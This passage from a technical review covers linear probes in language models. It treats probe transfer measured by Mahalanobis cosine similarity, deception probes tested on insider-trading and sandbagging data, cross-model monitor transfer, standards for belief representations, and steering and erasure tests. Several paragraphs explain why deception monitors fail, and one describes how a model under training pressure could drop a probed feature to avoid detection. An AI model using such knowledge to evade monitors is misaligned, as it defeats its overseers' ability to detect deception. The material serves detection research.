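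To explain transfer results, Ying and colleagues computed the MCS between the transferred probe and a reference probe trained on the target dataset. Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit predicting the transferred probe's AUROC from MCS had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the comparison to three models, several layers, and datasets on gender and general language tasks. The R² for MCS was between 0.93 and 0.99 in all eight conditions, while for the ordinary cosine it ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

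### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

The same paper derives the relation from the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the target data,

s = w·δ / √(wᵀCw).

Here w is the transferred probe, δ is the average activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class, and C is the average covariance within the two classes. The ratio s is the gap between the two classes' average scores, measured in within-class standard deviations.

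Suppose the classes are equally large and the scores in each are Gaussian. If we draw one positive and one negative example at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of w·δ and a variance of 2wᵀCw. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(s/√2).

For MCS, let the reference probe be the LDA direction v = C⁻¹δ, which has the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio, z. The covariance of the whole dataset is Σ = C + ¼δδᵀ, because the distance between the class averages adds to the spread within the classes. If we scale w so that wᵀCw = 1, then w·δ = s, and the three parts of the formula are

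wᵀΣv = s(1 + z²/4),

wᵀΣw = 1 + s²/4,

vᵀΣv = z²(1 + z²/4).

Putting them together gives

MCS = (s/z) × √[(1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4)],

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as z grows.

With s = 1, AUROC is Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76 and MCS is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. With s = 2, AUROC is Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92 and MCS is 2/√8 ≈ 0.71.

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | AUROC | MCS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
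| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

AUROC and MCS both level off as s rises, at first at a similar rate. AUROC rises by about 0.58 per unit of MCS between s = 0 and s = 1, and by about 0.62 between s = 1 and s = 2. Beyond s = 2, AUROC levels off faster than MCS, so the line bends near the top.

Ying and colleagues identify four conditions under which the straight line no longer holds. They tested the first two on real activations and the other two on simulated data.

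| Condition | Effect | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Σ is the covariance within classes, not of the whole dataset | MCS becomes s/z, which does not level off, so AUROC follows an S-shaped curve | 0.83 |
| The reference is a difference-of-means probe | The reference can be far from the best direction | 0.79 |
| The classes overlap heavily, so z is small | Each dataset has a line with a different slope | 0.67 |
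| One class is much larger than the other | The line becomes steeper | 0.84 |

The last condition matters for monitors, because harmful requests are usually a small minority of the traffic.

### An explanation that needs labels

MCS is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because fitting the reference probe requires labelled data from the target dataset. Anyone who has those labels can run the transferred probe on the same examples and measure its AUROC directly.

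The derivation also makes the high R² less surprising. When z is large, the reference probe's scores nearly match the labels, and s/√(4 + s²) is the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. Ying and colleagues calculated MCS on one half of the target data and AUROC on the other, so they were comparing two measures of how well the same probe separates the same classes. The result is still useful because it shows that probes with a low ordinary cosine can be nearly interchangeable. It also connects transfer to agreement between classifiers, since the theory behind agreement-on-the-line uses the same covariance-weighted cosine.

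Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised method such as CCS could provide the reference direction, which would remove the need for labels. But CCS can find a feature other than truth, so a high MCS could mean that both probes found the same wrong feature.

Researchers can measure a flip rate on a new dataset without labels, although a low rate does not rule out consistent errors. Any experiment that compares flip rate and MCS as predictors of transfer should account for the fact that MCS with a supervised reference already uses the target labels, which would give it a large advantage.

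### Harder statements and different prompts

The five kinds of truth that Ying and colleagues studied all involve fairly simple statements. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer can fail even within a single subject when the statements take more steps to check. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille," and a harder version listed five cities. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city lists. The model can check a two-city list by comparing two facts, without counting.

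Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. But probes trained on single operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", transferred to simple city statements with an average AUROC of 0.96. In these experiments, changing the subject therefore hurt transfer less than adding steps. The harder statements were also longer, so length could explain some of the drop.

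Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the truth directions for the two formats were almost at right angles. They measured this with ordinary cosine similarity, which can understate similarity, but AUROC also fell sharply at some layers when they moved probes from one format to the other. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Including the question also improved some transfers between subjects, and with it, the probes trained on single operations ranked the city statements perfectly.

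### Deception probes

Deception probes often fail to transfer to other datasets, although deception is often easy to detect within a single dataset. Natarajan and colleagues found that for nine of their ten deception datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest. The probe built from the default instructions, described earlier, averaged only 0.689.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined why such probes fail. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.706 on a model's reports about its insider trading, 0.874 on the model's confirmations or denials when asked about the trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

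They then took the 100 principal components along which the role-playing activations vary most. Probes trained on the target data with only these components had an AUROC of at least 0.869 on every target, so the components contained the information needed, but the original probe had weighted it badly.

To find a better subset, Yoo and Skapars added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on the target data. They still fitted the probe's weights to the role-playing examples. About 15 components raised AUROC to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports, and about 14 raised it to 0.832 on sandbagging. These scores come from target examples held out from the search. However, the search needed other labelled examples from the target, so it shows that a transferable direction exists but not how to find one for an unfamiliar dataset.

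Keeping the components that separate honest from deceptive answers in the target data did not always help transfer. When Yoo and Skapars selected components by their weights in a probe trained on sandbagging, the resulting role-playing probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. One possible reason is that some components relate to deception in opposite ways in the two datasets.

They also tried to choose components without target data. For each component, a language model read the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. A probe using the 19 best-rated components had an AUROC of 0.881 on the reports, which closed 78 per cent of the gap to the searched subset. On sandbagging, its AUROC was only 0.662, which closed 25 per cent of the gap. The study covers one model, one layer and one training dataset,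 so the method may work less well in other settings.

Perfect transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) trained probes in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on lies about one subject and tested them on lies about others. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000, but the subjects shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to detect the template's structure. When every dataset has the same format, a transfer matrix tests only transfer between subjects.

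### From one model to another

Researchers can also keep the task the same and transfer a probe to a different model. They cannot copy the probe's weights directly, because the same position in two models' activations generally has no shared meaning. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, identify an ideal case in which an exact conversion exists.

A language model calculates next-token scores by multiplying its final activation h by a matrix U. If a second model, with activation h′ and matrix U′, gives the same scores for every input, then Uh = U′h′. If neither matrix loses information and the activations vary in every dimension, then h′ = Ah for some invertible matrix A. Allowing for offsets in the scores makes this an affine map, h′ = Ah + b. A linear probe w on the first model then corresponds to the probe w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw on the second, which gives every input the same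 probe score apart from a constant.

Affine maps of the activations change the results of some methods but not others. Suppose two models have identical activations, except that the first coordinate is ten times as large in the second. LDA gives that coordinate a tenth of the weight in the second model, so its scores stay the same. Difference of means gives it ten times the weight, so the coordinate contributes 100 times as much to the score. MCS is also unchanged, but the ordinary cosine changes.

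Real models do not give identical outputs, so Lee and Kondor estimated a map between two models by running the same unlabelled texts through both. They aligned only the directions that 11 probes could read. Probes for five properties, moved from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, had AUROCs from 0.67 (jailbreaking) to 0.97 (sentiment). The jailbreaking probe had scored 0.97 on Qwen, so it lost most of its advantage over guessing. When the target model was randomly initialised, four of the five probes scored close to chance.

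This method is meant to fail on properties that the 11 probes do not cover, and Lee and Kondor treat such failures as a useful warning. In a test with eight probes, they transferred a probe for privacy violations that was not in the set. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.68 with the restricted alignment and 0.93 when they aligned the full activations. They call successes like the 0.93 result silent failures, because nothing in the method had indicated that the probe would work. Since the probe did work, the restricted method can also reject useful monitors.

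In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) run a fixed set of 300 to 600 example texts, called anchors, through each model instead of estimating a map. They describe each new input by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors, using all layers at once. Each input therefore has one number per anchor in every model, so a probe trained on these numbers can run on a new model without labelled data from it.

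In one task, probes read the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem and predicted whether the answer would be right. Probes trained and tested on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.818. Transferred probes had 0.780, which kept 88 per cent of the advantage over chance. They kept 85 per cent when predicting a safety classifier's verdicts and 91 per cent when predicting the correct options in quizzes. The angles do not change if one model's activations are a rotated or uniformly enlarged version of another's, but a general affine map would change them. The models must therefore have been more alike than Lee and Kondor's theorem requires.

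The method failed for mathematics on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. As with transfer between datasets, the property was readable from the model's activations, but the transferred probes did not detect it.

On quizzes, transfer was weakest for models that answered poorly. Every imported probe was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B for one version of TruthfulQA, while that model's own probe worked well. Bakker and Louizos suggest that transfer is less reliable for less accurate models. Alternatively, the imported probes may detect which option the model is about to choose. An accurate model usually chooses the correct option, so a probe for its choice would look like a probe for the truth. Testing the probes only on questions the new model gets wrong would distinguish the two kinds of probe.

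## Several criteria applied to the same truth probes

A truth probe may transfer well but read information that the model does not use, or it may find a direction that changes the model's answers but transfers badly. Two studies from 2026 therefore tested the same probes on several criteria. Both draw on *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a philosophical paper that proposes four standards for when an internal representation counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard more or less fully.

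### Four standards for a belief

Accuracy means a probe usually gives the right answer on statements whose truth the model should know. If a model has beliefs, true ones should help explain why it performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare testing on such statements to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one would start with talk about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy.

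A coherent representation gives consistent answers, so a probe that labels "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also label "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation of either as false. Stability under paraphrase is therefore part of coherence. The representation should also cover logical combinations of statements. If a probe gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.6, then by the laws of probability it must give "A and B" a probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

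A representation of truth is uniform if the same way of reading the activations works across subjects. If a direction pointed towards "true" for cities and towards "false" for numbers, a probe could separate true from false statements perfectly within each subject, but the representation would not be uniform.

The use criterion requires that the representation affect the model's output in the way a belief should. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

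### Why one standard is not enough

Accuracy tests require statements with settled answers, and on such statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. Adding negated statements lowered accuracy to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had been trained on other negated statements.

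Coherence tests can use questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A coherent probe should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. However, a probe that tracked what is true in an imaginary but consistent world would also pass, much as arbitrary features can satisfy CCS.

Herrmann and Levinstein say less about why uniformity or use alone is not enough, but similar counterexamples exist. A direction for sentence length could work the same way across every subject, and a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" would change its answers, but neither would represent truth. Use is also hard to test because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would give different answers.

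The four standards together may not be enough to identify a representation of truth. A representation of what most people accept could also be accurate on settled facts, largely coherent and uniform, and useful for predicting text. Telling the two apart requires testing on statements that most people get wrong.

The standards also apply to beliefs held at a single moment. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that truth probes' answers can depend on the sentences that come before a statement. This dependence need not be incoherent, since good reasoners change their minds in response to new evidence. A test of stability under paraphrase should therefore keep the surrounding text the same.

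Herrmann and Levinstein chose to look for beliefs inside models partly because models' behaviour offered little evidence in 2024, a reason that is weaker now. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from its responses to several prompts, treating each response as a noisy measurement. It tests this method on screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, and concludes that belief is a useful concept for predicting what highly capable models do in such settings. Researchers could compare a probe's output with beliefs inferred this way.

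### A test of all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to linear probes. They probed both the activations passed from layer to layer and the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

| Standard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sensitivity of probes to truth | Strong in large models |
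| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes tested across datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |
| Use | Changing activations along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |

The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

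The probes did worst on coherence, even though their accuracy was strong and their directions affected behaviour. These results are compatible because a probe can assign a probability of 0.9 to a true statement and 0.4 to its negation. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies both correctly, and its direction may well steer the model, but the two probabilities add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

The uniformity result depends on the training data, so it partly reflects the probe. A probe trained on diverse data may combine several directions that each work in one domain, and the general directions of Ying and colleagues may be combinations of this kind. Such a probe would be enough to detect truth in many domains, but it would not show that the model has a single representation of truth.

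### True, false or neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that most truth probes rest on three mistaken assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction, that human labels are a guide to the model's internal knowledge, and that the last token carries all the relevant information.

Their alternative has three labels. A statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports the statement, false if it sufficiently supports the negation, and neither if it sufficiently supports neither. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, a statement with a probability of 0.9 would be true, one with 0.1 false, and one with 0.5 neither.

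The study's datasets cover cities, medicines and word definitions, with 6,903 to 8,500 statements each. For the "neither" class, the researchers used made-up names, as in the synthetic statements of Dies and colleagues, and checked that the names did not already exist. Statements about real cities kept their human labels, although a small model may know nothing about some of those cities, so the study only partly avoids the second assumption.

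Their probe, sAwMIL, is the one that Dies and colleagues retrained with different labels. It uses multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a group of items and the method must work out which items matter. Here the group is the tokens of one statement. For the label "true", training has three stages:

1. Fit a linear classifier that looks for a few informative tokens in each true statement.
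2. Label the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only in the part that settles the statement's truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Label all other tokens as negative.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to the individual tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did the same for "false" and "neither", then combined the three classifiers into one that gives each label a probability. They also used conformal prediction, which uses separate labelled data to set cut-offs for which labels a probe allows. The cut-offs are set so that, on similar data, the allowed labels include the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time. The probe abstains if it allows no label or more than one.

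### Passing one criterion and failing another

The study used five criteria. Correlation means that a probe succeeds on held-out data from its training domain, and generalisation means that it succeeds on another domain. Selectivity here means that the probe does not label "neither" statements as true or false, and it does not involve subtracting a control task's accuracy. Manipulation means that intervening along the probe's direction changes the model's output, and locality means that the change affects relevant words more than unrelated ones.

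Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested six methods on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the methods were binary probes trained only on true and false statements. When conformal prediction gave no single label, they counted the probe's answer as "neither".

A difference-of-means probe on Llama-3-8B separated true from false city statements well, but it also confidently labelled most statements about invented cities as true or false. The binary probes generally had this problem. They also transferred poorly and performed worse when scoring every token instead of only the last. sAwMIL transferred best and did about equally well on the last token and the whole statement.

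Some of sAwMIL's advantage comes from the training data, since the binary probes were not trained on any "neither" statements. An ordinary three-way classifier trained on the last token performed about as well as sAwMIL when tested on that token, although it transferred less well and did worse on whole statements. A probe could also identify the "neither" class by detecting unusual names rather than a lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the "neither" statements are only a substitute for real gaps in a model's knowledge.

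The difference-of-means probe may also have been at a disadvantage in transfer because the study corrected its scores for the covariance within each class, which makes it equivalent to LDA. LDA probes also transferred worse than others in the earlier comparison on Llama-2-13b-chat.

The study's evidence that truth and falsehood are not opposites is also weaker than it appears. The directions for "true" and "false" did not point in exactly opposite ways, but a third class can cause this even when truth and falsehood are opposites. Suppose true statements have activations of (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" ones (0, 3). The true and false activations are exact opposites, but the maximum-margin direction that separates true statements from the rest is (3, −1), and the one for false statements is (−3, −1). The cosine between these directions is −0.8, whereas exactly opposite directions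 would have a cosine of −1.

### Testing causal use by steering

To test manipulation and locality, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took the start of a true statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and moved its last activation along a probe's direction. They measured how much this changed the log-probabilities of the correct ending, "Latvia", and a random ending of the same length. They then repeated this in the opposite direction.

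The effect is the difference between the two shifts for the correct ending, minus the same difference for the random ending. Suppose moving the activation forwards changes the log-probability of "Latvia" by +0.5 and moving it backwards changes it by −0.3, while the random ending changes by +0.2 and −0.1. The differences are 0.8 and 0.3, so the effect is 0.5. Without the random ending, a direction that made all endings more likely would appear to affect truth specifically.

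The table gives the effects at the larger of two steering strengths, divided by the residual standard deviation and pooled over 48 combinations of model and dataset. TTPD is a binary probe that fits one direction for truth and another for whether a statement is negated.

| Probe | Pooled effect | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Three-way classifier, last token | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
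| TTPD | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

TTPD steered the models almost as well as sAwMIL, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges, but it failed on transfer and often mislabelled "neither" statements. Causal effect alone would therefore not have distinguished the two probes.

Two features of the test limit what it shows about truth. It takes the absolute value of the effect, so a direction would also count as successful if pushing towards "true" made the correct ending less likely. Also, "The city of Riga is in" is incomplete, so it is neither true nor false. The test therefore measures how a direction affects the choice of an ending, not how the model uses its classification of a finished statement as true or false.

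Marks and Tegmark tested finished statements instead. They asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its activations for the statement from the true side to the false side, or the reverse, and measured the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False". This comes closer to testing whether the model uses a judgement of truth, but it covers only one kind of answer.

### Removing a direction and refitting the probe

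Researchers also test causal use by erasure. They remove the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction, let the model continue, and measure its accuracy. If w has length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

*Refit the Probe* argues that the change in a model's accuracy after a probe's direction is erased does not show whether the model needs the information, because the information may still be there. Researchers often interpret a large fall as evidence that the model needs it, and no fall as evidence that it does not. Suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Erasing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. The model's accuracy falls if it reads the first number and stays the same if it reads the second, although y is still available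 in both cases.

The experiment used small four-layer models of five designs, including transformers and Mamba, which updates a running memory. Each model learned one of three tasks: the odd-or-even task described earlier, tracking the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects, or tracking the depth of nested brackets. Four random seeds for each pairing of design and task gave 60 runs.

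After one direction was removed, refitted probes were within 0.02 of their original accuracy in 58 runs. On the odd-or-even task, for example, a refitted probe on a Mamba model scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the removal. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but a refitted probe still predicted the bracket depth perfectly.

The paper then removed one direction after another, refitting each time, and stopped when no linear probe beat chance or when 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. Losses are fractions of the model's advantage over guessing.

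| Task | Model | Directions removed | Refitted probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.500) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Odd or even | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.500) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Odd or even | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Reordering | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

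On the odd-or-even and reordering tasks, removing one direction had reduced the models' performance by less than 5 per cent. Removing the larger sets of directions reduced it by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of model and task. The information that had seemed unused was therefore probably important.

The exception was Mamba on the odd-or-even task, where the four runs differed greatly. In one run, removing 23 directions left a refitted probe at 0.514, close to guessing, but did not affect the model's performance. The information must have remained in a non-linear form or come from elsewhere.

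Removing this many directions can do other damage. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions eliminated more than half of the transformer's advantage over guessing. The comparison was clearer with only 32 directions, where removing the probe directions caused a loss of 0.829 and removing random ones caused a loss of 0.038. But the random sets matched the probe sets only in number of directions, and activations usually varied much more along the probe directions. Some of the remaining loss may come from removing other information that shares those directions.

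The erasure was also often incomplete. The procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Erasure was even less complete in larger pretrained models, where only 4 of 16 cases reached chance. On the odd-or-even task, removing 256 of 768 dimensions reduced Pythia-160M's advantage by 71 per cent and Mamba-130M's by 89 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for random directions.

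The argument applies to the direction a fitted probe happens to use, not to every direction. In the example with two copies, the difference between the class averages is (1, 1), and projecting out that direction removes both copies. The paper's probes were logistic regressions, so its result may not hold for LEACE, which equalises the class averages.

The refitting result matters more for some claims than for others. If removing one direction does much more damage than removing comparable random ones, the model depends on that direction, which is evidence of what Herrmann and Levinstein call use. This does not show that the model needs the information in every form. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model may be using another copy of the information.

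### Whether a detector needs causal use

A probe can work as a detector even if the model's output doesn't depend on the feature it reads, as long as that feature correlates with what the probe is meant to detect wherever people use it. For example, a probe could read a by-product of lying that has no effect on what the model says next. Transfer tests measure the reliability of such a by-product more directly than steering does.

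Choosing a detector by its causal effect could make it worse, so a detector for bracket depth should use the layer where the probe is most accurate. In *Refit the Probe*, the bracket-depth probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8 per cent), but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where removing its direction caused a drop of less than 1 percentage point, compared with 46 points at layer 19.

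Causal use may still help a probe keep working when the model changes. If further training rewards a model for avoiding detection, the model could lose an unused by-product without getting worse at its task, but losing a representation it relies on should hurt its performance. This protection is limited if the model stores the information more than once. In the example with two copies, a model that relied on the second number could change the first and avoid detection without performing worse.

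Some monitoring questions are about whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and gives its reasons. Even if a probe could read a candidate's race from the activations with perfect accuracy, that would not show that race affected the recommendation. To find out, an auditor would have to change the representation of race and see whether the recommendation changed. If erasing one direction made no difference, the model might still be using race information encoded elsewhere. The auditor would also need to refit the probe to check for this before concluding that the model had ignored race.
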